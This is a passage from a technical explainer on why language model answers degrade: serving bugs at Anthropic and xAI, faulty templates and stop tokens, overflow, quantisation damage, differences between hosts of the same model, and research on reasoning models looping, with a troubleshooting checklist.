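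The routing was also "sticky", so the server that answered a request usually received the follow-up messages too. As a result, a few people got bad answers repeatedly while most saw nothing unusual. If each message had been routed independently, a 0.8% error rate would have given a person who sent 50 messages a one-in-three chance of at least one bad answer, and a long run of bad answers would have been almost impossible. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

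Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumes that the servers ran a version of the model trained somewhat differently. This would explain the worse answers, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

The second bug did affect the choice of tokens. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers, and an optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. In Anthropic's example, someone who asked a question in English might find the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer. Other users got Chinese characters or obvious syntax errors in code. Top-p could not filter out these tokens because they already had a high probability.

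A Thai word in an English sentence is easy to notice, and a syntax error usually stops a program from running. The same fault could presumably also have produced an ordinary English word or a valid but wrong variable name, which few readers would have traced to a server. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests was affected or identify the optimisation, so outsiders can't test this part of its account.

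### The compiler bug that an older fix had hidden

The third bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the chip's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that turns the model's code into chip instructions, could therefore switch some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then worked with differently rounded numbers.

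Suppose, for example, that the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4000. The 16-bit format rounds both to about 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits, 0.4010, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that maximum, even the most likely token is discarded, although by definition it should pass the test.

The engineers first added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem properly and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a second fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, Anthropic used an *approximate top-k*, which saves time by allowing mistakes among the least probable tokens. An exact ranking is slower because the models are spread over dozens of chips, and the probabilities must be sorted across all of them. For certain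 batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made the approximate version return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token.

Whether a request failed could therefore depend on how many other requests the server was handling, which operations ran before and after, and even whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code returned the right answer when the engineers ran it on an ordinary processor.

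When the best token is lost, the second choice at many steps is still a sensible word, so the answer is slightly worse but not gibberish. Where only one continuation is right, such as a closing bracket or the last digit of a sum, the second choice is an error. Anthropic doesn't describe this bug's symptoms in detail, but a mixture of slightly weaker text and occasional plain mistakes would be hard to recognise as a single fault.

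Anthropic rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had, and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits. Outsiders can check this part of the postmortem best, because it includes a short program that triggers the compiler bug.

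### Why the Claude bugs took weeks to find

The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual complaints about any popular service. By late August there were too many to dismiss, but they contradicted one another because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked the increase to that day's routing change, which seemed ordinary.

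Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks and releases changes to a small group of servers first, but its tests missed the problems users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues found similar recovery in the models they tested, which usually reached the right answer after a step full of random characters.

Tests were also unlikely to detect the fault while it affected few requests. If the healthy model scores 80% on a benchmark and misrouted requests score only 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average by 0.16 percentage points. A test would need roughly 250,000 questions to distinguish that drop from chance at two standard errors. At the 16% peak, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 600 questions would be enough. But those questions would have to go through the same routing as customers' requests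 while it was failing. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would not detect the fault, however many questions it used.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about.

Anthropic disclosed the problems in stages. It first reported 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4 and 4.1 (Willison, 2025). On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, described two more bugs, which affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and published the full postmortem on 17 September.

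Anthropic says it has since developed tests that better distinguish a working copy of a model from a broken one, and that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also checks for unexpected characters before deploying a change, and is building tools to investigate users' reports while protecting their privacy. The tests on live systems address the misrouting most directly. The character check would catch the Thai greeting, but not a wrong English word.

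Some engineers found this insufficient. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn points to an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one piece of code returns the right result. A test that compares the approximate top-k with an exact one is easy to write and might have exposed the compiler bug long before it affected customers. But the test would have needed to cover many batch sizes and run inside the complete program, because whether the bug appeared depended on the surrounding operations.

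Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wonders in the same article whether using three kinds of hardware is worth the trouble. It does multiply the work of testing, but neither of the two token-selection bugs reached Bedrock or Vertex AI, so customers there still had a sound copy of the model while the main service was faulty.

Readers also disagreed about the company's openness. Willison was glad to see so much detail. Kellogg appreciated it too, but called it the minimum level of transparency and thought customers were owed more. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. This claim is harder to judge than the account of the bugs, because the postmortem contains no data that outsiders could use to check it.

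### Two accounts from 2026

A similar wave of complaints in 2026 had causes outside the model's calculations. For six weeks, users of Claude Code reported a decline in quality, with very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed three unrelated product changes made in March and April, one of which concerned how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Each change reached a different group of users at a different time. The changes did not affect the weights or the API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April and reset subscribers' usage limits.

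The two episodes looked much alike to users. Both involved contradictory reports, overlapping causes and weeks of uncertainty. But a developer who called the model through the API in spring 2026 would have found nothing wrong with it, while in August 2025 many API users were affected too. Sending the same prompt through the API and through the affected product is therefore an easy way to narrow down where a fault lies, if the test is repeated often enough to average out ordinary variation.

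The Chinese company Zhipu AI described a case closer to the earlier ones. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters when using the models as coding agents, through a service that handles hundreds of millions of calls a day. The trouble appeared under high load. A model's weights don't change with load, so this points to the serving software, where batches grow and servers compete for memory at busy times.

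### Grok, August 2026

The Grok word salad containing "planets" and "cheese" has no such explanation. The American Bazaar says the first reports came on 19 August 2026 and involved Grok Lite, with none from Grok accounts on the social network X. One user typed "balls" and got an answer that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Another user received "people stable stage right professional on steel". McKay also reports an answer that opened with the one-word sentence "skin", and a user whose source links led to sites about reinforcement learning research.

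The nearest thing to an official statement is a reply from the Grok account on X, which called the "pure word salad" a "rare temporary generation glitch" and pointed out that the status page showed no incidents. The American Bazaar treats this as a statement by the company. McKay attributes it to the account and doubts its value, since a chatbot's reports about its own malfunctions are unreliable. A model cannot inspect the servers it runs on, and ChatGPT's voice mode could not name the right model. The phrase "generation glitch" could describe any fault in this section. xAI does not appear to have published a cause, the number of people affected or the date of a repair.

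The samples consist almost entirely of common English words, complete and correctly spelled. If the temperature had been far too high and the vocabulary unfiltered, they should also contain word fragments and foreign scripts, as apparently happened in the WordPress thread. Excessive temperature is therefore a less likely explanation, unless a top-k filter was also applied. The output looks more like that of a model that no longer uses its input properly and falls back on frequent words. A faulty kernel, damaged weights or a mix-up in the stored results from earlier tokens could cause this.

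The gibberish was restricted to Grok Lite, which suggests a fault in one model or one group of servers. Sticky routing, as at Anthropic, could explain why some users kept getting gibberish after refreshing the page while TechCrunch's journalists never saw any. A fault that appears only at certain batch sizes would look much the same from outside, and no one can tell the two apart without the company's records.

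## Faults in locally run and third-party copies of a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine each step of its operation, whereas only xAI can inspect the servers behind Grok. Many people run open-weight models on their own computers, and dozens of companies sell access to them. The published weights are the same for everyone, but the chat template, number format, degree of compression and software that reads the output can differ. A mistake in any of these can make a good model look broken.

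### Wrong templates and missing end tokens

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Developers often use these models to make *tool calls*, structured requests that tell other software to do something, such as run a search or open a file. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran a K2 model on the serving program vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests. The vLLM copy produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 from the same requests, with no format errors.

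The main fault was at the end of the prompt, where a chat template normally adds special tokens that open the model's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template's code lists by name. Kimi's code accepted the option that adds these tokens but did not list it, so vLLM dropped it without warning. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The developer found the fault by building the prompt with Kimi's own tokeniser and sending vLLM the finished text, which made most of the failures disappear.

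Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. If an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a list with one empty entry, and the template copied the list's programming notation into the prompt. The model therefore received characters that the user would never have seen. After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007).

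A model may give a good answer and then invent further conversation if the server's list of stop tokens is incomplete. The server stops generating text when the model produces a token on this list. Some models use one token to end a turn and another to end a document. If the list has only the second, the server continues generating text after the model ends its turn. In training conversations, the user's next message usually comes at this point, so the model is likely to write one and then answer it. The invented conversation continues until it reaches the length limit.

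The same symptom appears if someone trains a model further on conversations that lack the end token. Correcting the server's list doesn't help in that case, because the model no longer reliably produces the token.

### Prompts cut to fit the context window

People who run a model can set its context window below the developer's maximum to save memory. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found that the window varies by company.

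When a prompt is too long, the software can return an error or cut the text and continue. Suppose a program has a context window of 4,096 tokens and reserves 1,000 for the answer, and a user sends 200 tokens of instructions followed by a 6,000-token report. If the program keeps only the last 3,096 tokens, it removes the instructions and nearly half of the report. The answer may be fluent but fail to follow the instructions, or it may wrongly state that the report doesn't mention something on its first page. In a long chat, the model may follow a rule for an hour and then stop because the message containing the rule no longer fits.

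A simple test for whether the input was cut is to put an invented code word in the first line and ask for it at the end. The server's count of input tokens can also reveal a cut, but it isn't always reliable. In *DeepSeek API usage reports extremely inflated token counts*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of a hosted DeepSeek model reports a count of 878,912 tokens for 21,864 characters, or about 40 tokens per character. The same user later got an error, rather than a silent cut, for input above 262,144 tokens.

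### Numbers too large for a 16-bit format

Many developers publish weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits. Some older graphics chips don't support it, so people convert the model to fp16, which is also 16-bit and keeps more digits, but its largest number is 65,504. If a calculation multiplies 300 by 300, bf16 stores 90,112 instead of 90,000, which rarely matters, but fp16 stores infinity.

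Before the softmax takes exponentials, it normally subtracts the largest score from every score. If that score is infinite, the subtraction includes infinity minus infinity, which has no defined value. The computer stores the result as "not a number", and every sum that includes it also becomes "not a number". Eventually all the logits may be invalid. Some programs then crash, while others pick the first token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary and many of its descendants, that token is an exclamation mark, so the user may see a long row of them.

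Since the size of the intermediate numbers depends on the text, one prompt can work while another fails every time. Running the failing prompt in bf16 or 32 bits shows whether overflow is the cause.

### What heavy quantisation does

Quantisation reduces the number of bits per weight. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits and a little over 4 GB at 4 bits, so it can fit on a much smaller graphics card. The usual method takes a group of weights, often 128, and rounds each one to the nearest of 2^b evenly spaced values, where b is the number of bits. The spacing is

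s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

For weights between −0.3 and 0.3, the gap between adjacent values is 0.04 at 4 bits, 0.086 at 3 bits and 0.2 at 2 bits, where only four values remain. Better methods adjust the weights not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors (GPTQ) or protect the weights that affect the output most (AWQ).

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the best method, using 8 bits for the weights and the intermediate results lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using 4 bits for the weights alone lowered it by 1.4 points in the smallest model and 0.8 points in one with 32 billion parameters. At 3 bits, the losses rose to more than 10 points in the smallest model and about 3 points in the 32-billion-parameter model.

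Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, went down to 2 bits. The table gives average scores, in percent, on nine tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions:

| Model | 16 bits | 3 bits, GPTQ | 2 bits, GPTQ | 2 bits, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9 | 72.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 76.4 | 2.9 | 70.7 |

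The last column shows results after retraining, in which the compressed model generated its own answers and the original model supplied better probabilities for each token. Bit width alone is a poor guide to quality. At 3 bits, the smallest model scored 52.0% with AutoRound, a rival method that needs no such retraining, compared with 16.1% with GPTQ.

Compressing a model can ruin its performance on hard tasks without visibly affecting easy ones, so someone who tries a few simple questions after downloading a compressed model could easily conclude that it works. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found that a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-32B lost only 0.4 points on easy science questions, but 28 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 53 on the harder AIME competition. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 92.4% to 17.2% on MATH-500.

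Compressed models also repeat themselves more:

| Model and test | What the researchers counted | 16 bits | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | Answers that end in repeated text | 12% | 70% at 2.79 bits |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Answers that end in repeated text | 2% | 30% at 2.79 bits |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | Wrong answers that repeat themselves | 0% | 11.4–54.0% at 2 bits |
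| Qwen3-4B, AIME | Wrong answers that repeat themselves | One answer | 6.7–11.1% at 3 bits |

The first two rows come from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, who stored half of the weight groups at 4 bits and the rest at 1.58. The other rows come from Zheng and colleagues, and the two teams counted different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. All the compressed models in the table had some training to repair the damage, so simple rounding could be worse. When Chen and colleagues only rounded the weights, their three Qwen3 models scored zero on every test that required written answers.

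Repetition becomes more common as an answer gets longer and errors have more time to build up. In Zheng and colleagues' 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B, before the main retraining, repeated tokens made up 6.7% of roughly the first 4,000 tokens of an answer and 21.1% of the tokens beyond roughly 8,000.

Other answers are long without being strictly repetitive. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits with AWQ. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the model reached the right result but did not keep it. The 16-bit version did this 19 times. The compressed model differed most from the original at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and least at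 mathematical symbols.

Researchers disagree about whether 4-bit models write longer answers. Liu and colleagues found no noticeable increase. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured average increases of 4% to 14% in two Qwen3 models with the better compression methods, and over 40% with simple rounding. They used only 100 questions per test, or 30 for AIME, so small differences may be due to chance. Longer answers can cancel out the speed gained from compression. On one set of reasoning problems, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the 16-bit version took 285, even though the 4-bit version produced tokens faster.

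### Compressing the stored context

A server keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a *KV cache*. The cache grows with the text, so people who work with long documents often compress it too.

Liu and colleagues found that the method used to compress a model's cache to 4 bits can greatly affect how well the model performs. One method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 63.3% to 61.6%, while another lowered it to 6.3%. Both worked well on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The smaller model's cache contained a few extremely large values, which the second method couldn't separate from the rest.

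Such values do so much harm because they widen the spacing between the levels to which numbers are rounded. If a group of numbers lies between −1 and 1, a 4-bit format spaces its levels 0.13 apart. Adding a single value of 100 increases the spacing to 6.7. All the ordinary numbers then round to the same level, so most of what the model stored about the earlier text is lost. The weights remain intact, and a very short prompt may still get a sensible reply.

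Some newer models keep a fixed-size running summary, called a recurrent state, for part of the context. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that a Kimi model whose state was uniformly compressed to 4-bit precision wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost none right. A compression method that takes into account where errors do the most harm kept the answers close to their normal length with the same number of bits.

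### Broken characters

A model may write a rare Chinese character as several byte tokens, as it does with many emojis. The three bytes of 粗 ("thick"), for example, are E7 B2 97, and a tokeniser may split them into one token for E7 B2 and another for 97. Neither token is a valid character on its own, so a server that decodes them one at a time prints the replacement character � for each. To avoid this, the server must hold back the first two bytes until the third arrives.

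These marks differ from unwanted but valid characters, which the server decodes correctly. For example, a DeepSeek model put a Chinese character into code.

In August 2026 a user of NVIDIA's developer forum posted *Critical UTF-8 Corruption Issue (Replacement Character �)*, about a model called Inkling. When NVIDIA's serving software ran the model, Chinese texts of about 1,500 characters contained replacement marks in random places. A character could appear correctly early in a text and break later. The user reported that the same prompt and settings produced clean text on Inkling's direct service, and that other models on the same NVIDIA servers did not have the problem.

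This is one user's report, and the user is guessing at the causes. The leading guess is that the software splits characters while sending the text. But the marks also appeared when the server sent the whole answer at once, so splits between parts of a live stream can't be the full explanation. The server may assemble complete answers from pieces it has already decoded wrongly.

The user also rules out the model itself, which the evidence doesn't justify. NVIDIA's copy may use a different number format or more compression than the direct service, and a slightly altered model could choose a wrong final byte for a rare character. To settle this, the post suggests using Inkling's original tokeniser to decode all the token numbers from NVIDIA's server in one pass. If the text is clean, the server decoded it badly, and if the marks remain, the model produced bytes that don't form a character.

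### Leaked tool-call markers

A model can only produce tokens, so it writes a tool call as text between special markers. Each family of models has its own format. The server needs a *parser*, a program that finds the markers and converts the text between them into the form other software requires.

The forum user who reported the implausible token counts also found raw markers in DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers, including the one that opens a block of tool calls. The user suspects that NVIDIA's software doesn't fully parse DeepSeek's format. If so, the request for a search or a file appears as text, and the tool never runs. A parser can also miss a marker that arrives in two pieces if it checks each piece separately.

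A mismatch can also cause a tool call to be lost. Kimi K2 should label its calls in the style "functions.search:2". If the conversation history came from another system and contained labels like "search:0", the model sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser needed a full stop to split the label, so it discarded the otherwise valid call. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by rewriting old labels before they reach the model.

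### The same model from different companies

In November 2025 Moonshot compared its own service with other copies of K2, using 4,000 requests. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* first measures whether a copy calls tools on the same occasions as the official service. If P is the share of the copy's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official calls that the copy also made, the agreement is

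F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The official service averaged only 84% when Moonshot ran it again, because sampling is random, so the company accepts anything above 80%. The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results for the model K2 0905:

| Service or software | Agreement on when to call | Tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
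| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

The vLLM results match those of the repaired copy in *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The paper puts that copy's agreement with the official service at 83.6%, about as high as the official service's agreement with itself. Yet almost a quarter of the copy's calls had format errors. The developer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the model to tokens that fit an available tool, but vLLM had no such component.

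Four companies, including Together, had format scores of 72% to 73%, so they may well have run similar open-source software without this safeguard. A low format score therefore doesn't show that a company damaged the weights. Nebius made only half as many calls as the official service, which looks more like the template fault in the first vLLM test, although the figures alone can't confirm it.

Moonshot sells access to K2 and has an interest in the comparison, but it published the scoring program and half of the requests, so others can check the method. The results don't carry over from one model to the next. DeepInfra's format score was 100% on K2 but 86.9% on the related K2 Thinking, while Together's was 72.0% on K2 and 84.6% on K2 Thinking.

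Copies of the same model still differed widely in 2026. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces September scores from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. DeepSeek's own copy of V4 Flash scored 90.2% on difficult science questions and 81.3% on a test of tool use, while DigitalOcean's scored 75.3% and 58.4%. Sail Research's copy did badly on the science questions (70.8%) but used tools about as well as most others (75.2%), so the tool-use test alone would have missed its problem.

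### The order in which to test the causes

The cheapest way to find a fault is to start from a copy that should work and change one thing at a time.

1. Run the unquantised weights with the developer's template, recommended sampling settings and a short prompt. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot attributes a significant share of the odd scores that users reported for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Its service now enforces a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. If the failure persists under official conditions, the model or the prompt is the likelier cause. Someone without the hardware can use the developer's own hosted service for this step.
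2. Use the prompt that failed, and compare the token numbers that reach the model with those from the official tokeniser and template. This exposes a wrong template, a missing opening for the model's turn, and a prompt that the software has cut.
3. Read the raw output tokens before the server decodes or parses them. If they contain a correct end token, character or tool call that the user never gets, the fault lies in the server's stop list, decoder or parser.
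4. If the model ran in fp16, repeat the failing prompt in bf16 or 32 bits to test for overflow.
5. Add quantisation in stages, first to the weights and then to the stored context, and test each stage on long problems. Moonshot includes competition mathematics in its checks because long answers reveal cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss.
6. Turn on time-saving features last, including the reuse of stored results between requests that begin with the same text. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, found that this feature changed an agent's sequence of steps in 36.2% of episodes at 16 bits and 75.0% at 4 bits. With it off, repeated runs were identical in all 800 episodes. In a simpler test with single questions, the feature changed the results of individual tasks but not the overall accuracy, so one changed answer isn't enough to show that a copy has become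 worse.

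## Why models get stuck repeating themselves

Heavy compression makes a model repeat itself more often, but uncompressed models running on sound software also get stuck. A loop starts when the most probable next step leads back to an earlier point in the text, and each repetition makes another more likely. Reasoning models are especially prone to loops because they write thousands of tokens before they answer and because their training text contains many examples of going back and starting again.

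### An old problem that returned

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) drew wide attention to repetition. Models such as GPT-2 wrote generic, repetitive text when the software kept choosing the most probable continuation, and the paper introduced top-p sampling as a remedy.

Raschka gives an example of how repetition leads to more repetition. If a model has written "The main reason is" twice, the text now contains a repeated pattern, which makes a third copy more likely. The software never checks whether a whole phrase has appeared before.

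Loops became less common as models grew and developers trained them on better examples of conversations. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how they came back with reasoning models. In the Phi-4 family, for example, the ordinary chat model rarely looped, while the reasoning models made from it looped in more than 40% of their answers to hard mathematics problems. A chain of thought often restates a fact, checks a step or abandons an approach, which can be useful but also returns the model to an earlier point in its reasoning.

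### Looping on competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, limiting each answer to 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated some 30-token sequence so that it occurred at least 20 times.

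The criterion is strict to avoid false alarms. When the researchers loosened it to 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the share of OpenThinker3-1.5B's outputs counted as looping rose from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were legitimate repetition, such as a formula that a solution needed again and again.

OpenThinker3-1.5B is a *distilled* model, meaning its developers trained it on answers written by a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the difference suggests errors in what the student learned.

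Looping also depended on problem difficulty. From each of the four 15-problem exams, the researchers took the five problems that a model solved most often at temperature 0.8 and the five it solved least often. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems, where they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would present it.

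### When an easy step beats a hard one

One AIME problem pairs up twelve letters to form six two-letter words and asks for the probability that the last word in alphabetical order contains a G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in order, until it wrote little else. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model continue from there five times each, using greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time, while the teacher never did. The teacher's runs produced two distinct solutions, one of which missed a case.

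Their first explanation is that restating a fact is easy to learn, while the right next step is hard. Suppose that the training text goes back with probability p and makes progress with probability 1 − p. Going back always looks the same, but there are n possible ways forward, each of them right equally often, and the model can't tell which one fits the problem at hand. It therefore has to use one set of probabilities for every case. If q_0 is its probability of going back and q_i its probability of the i-th way forward, training maximises

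p ln q_0 + ((1 − p)/n) (ln q_1 + ln q_2 + ... + ln q_n)

with all the q's adding up to one. The maximum lies at the overall frequencies:

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n

If a model gives going back a probability of p = 0.3 and splits the other 0.7 evenly among n = 5 ways forward that it can't tell apart, each way forward gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then always goes back, because that is the most likely single option, even though the training text moves forward 70% of the time. If the model returns to the same point with the same probabilities, it loops forever. Greedy decoding goes back whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 here, so three indistinguishable ways forward are enough.

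Real models can take the whole text into account, so Pipis and colleagues checked whether the effect also occurs in a small language model with about 85 million parameters. They trained it on walks through a network where a start point leads to a junction with five onward paths, one of which ends at the goal. At every point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The choice at the junction is hard to learn because only the far end of the correct path distinguishes it from the others.

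With greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. The loops almost disappeared when the paths were shorter, which made the choice easier to learn.

### When the same mistake keeps coming back

On another problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B did move forward but kept making the same mistake. It had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After setting the last digit, it forgot to subtract that digit from a sum, reached a contradiction and started again. It then repeated this cycle several times.

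The second explanation covers cases like this one, where no step is especially hard. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each walk followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted from one visit to the next. It ranked the same path first on 80% of consecutive visits, compared with the 20% expected if the errors were independent.

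The bias must lie partly in what the model learned. The path it ranked second was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and copying earlier choices can't explain this because greedy decoding never takes the second choice. Greedy decoding turned these small errors into loops in which the model visited its preferred path 12 times on average, and it found the goal only 44% of the time.

Better training examples removed this kind of loop. When the training walks were slightly biased toward untried paths, the model never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always found the goal.

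### Why a higher temperature is only a stopgap

A higher temperature makes a model sample less probable steps more often, and in all nine models looping fell as temperature rose. How much this helps depends on the size of the underlying errors. In the example with p = 0.3 and n = 5, a model sampling at temperature 1 leaves the junction 70% of the time, so it soon breaks the loop. But it takes the right path in only one in five departures, because it hasn't learned which path is right.

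The experiments on the network show the same contrast. Where the choice was hard to learn, the researchers added some wrong turns to the training walks so the model could learn to explore. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 67 steps, versus 25 for a perfect learner, and 72% reached the goal within the limit. Where the errors were small, the walks were as long as a perfect learner's and about 99% reached the goal. Real models resembled the first case, in that the distilled students still wrote longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures. But the network is far simpler than a mathematics problem, and Pipis and colleagues expect other causes to contribute in real models.

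Raising the temperature can also worsen a model's answers, though looping can hide this effect. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training two small models to avoid loops. Before this training, their test scores improved as the temperature rose and looping fell. Afterwards, they scored best near temperature 0 and got worse near 1. Some of the apparent benefit of random exploration may therefore come only from escaping loops.

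### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a model is repeating a phrase, the text is predictable, so the chance that the loop continues is easy to calculate. Suppose a phrase has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99. The chance of another complete copy is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the loop lasts for about nine more copies on average. If repetition raises each probability to 0.999, the average rises to about 99 more copies.

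Top-p can remove even this small chance of escape. With a threshold of 0.9, the software discards every alternative once the next token of the phrase has a probability of at least 0.9. All ten tokens in the example reach that probability, so the loop never ends. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calls this a lock and tests eleven small open-weight models on texts that repeat a sentence or a piece of code up to 200 times. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked during the last ten repetitions. Without any filter, none of them were locked.

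In practice, a tiny chance of escaping a loop is hardly better than none. At temperature 0.6 without filters, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and JSON records, compared with 59 with its recommended filters. Sampling at temperature 1 without filters eliminated such loops in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of its answers that supplied at least 90% of the requested items fell from 53% to 23%.

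### Repeated meaning before repeated words

Loops often begin before any sentence repeats word for word. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve long arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and four involve keeping track of many steps (the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, route planning and logical paradoxes). The instructions tell the model to write out every step.

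Duan and colleagues distinguish *numerical loops*, which repeat digits, from *statement loops*, which repeat sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model. Statement loops occurred in only 0% to 3% of answers from base and chat models, but reached 45% in one reasoning model. This fits the view that examples of backtracking and rechecking make reasoning models vulnerable to looping.

The researchers traced how statement loops form by averaging the model's internal vectors over each sentence and sorting the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The sentences began cycling through the same few groups before any text repeated exactly, so the model was already going over the same ideas in different words.

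Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition, and the model relied on them more heavily. They tend to appear when a model has failed to find a solution and tries again. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found a related pattern in Nvidia's Nemotron models, where "alternatively" was more than four times as common in wrong chains of thought as in right ones. Numerical loops start differently. For example, a calculation may call for a long run of zeros, which then fills the recent text.

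Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of both kinds of loop to the model's attention, which concentrates on the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. When the recent text consists of repetition, the model has little else to base its next token on.

The early cycling makes a warning possible. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score x_i, which is high if the model's internal vectors resemble those of a loop. A running total then adds up the scores:

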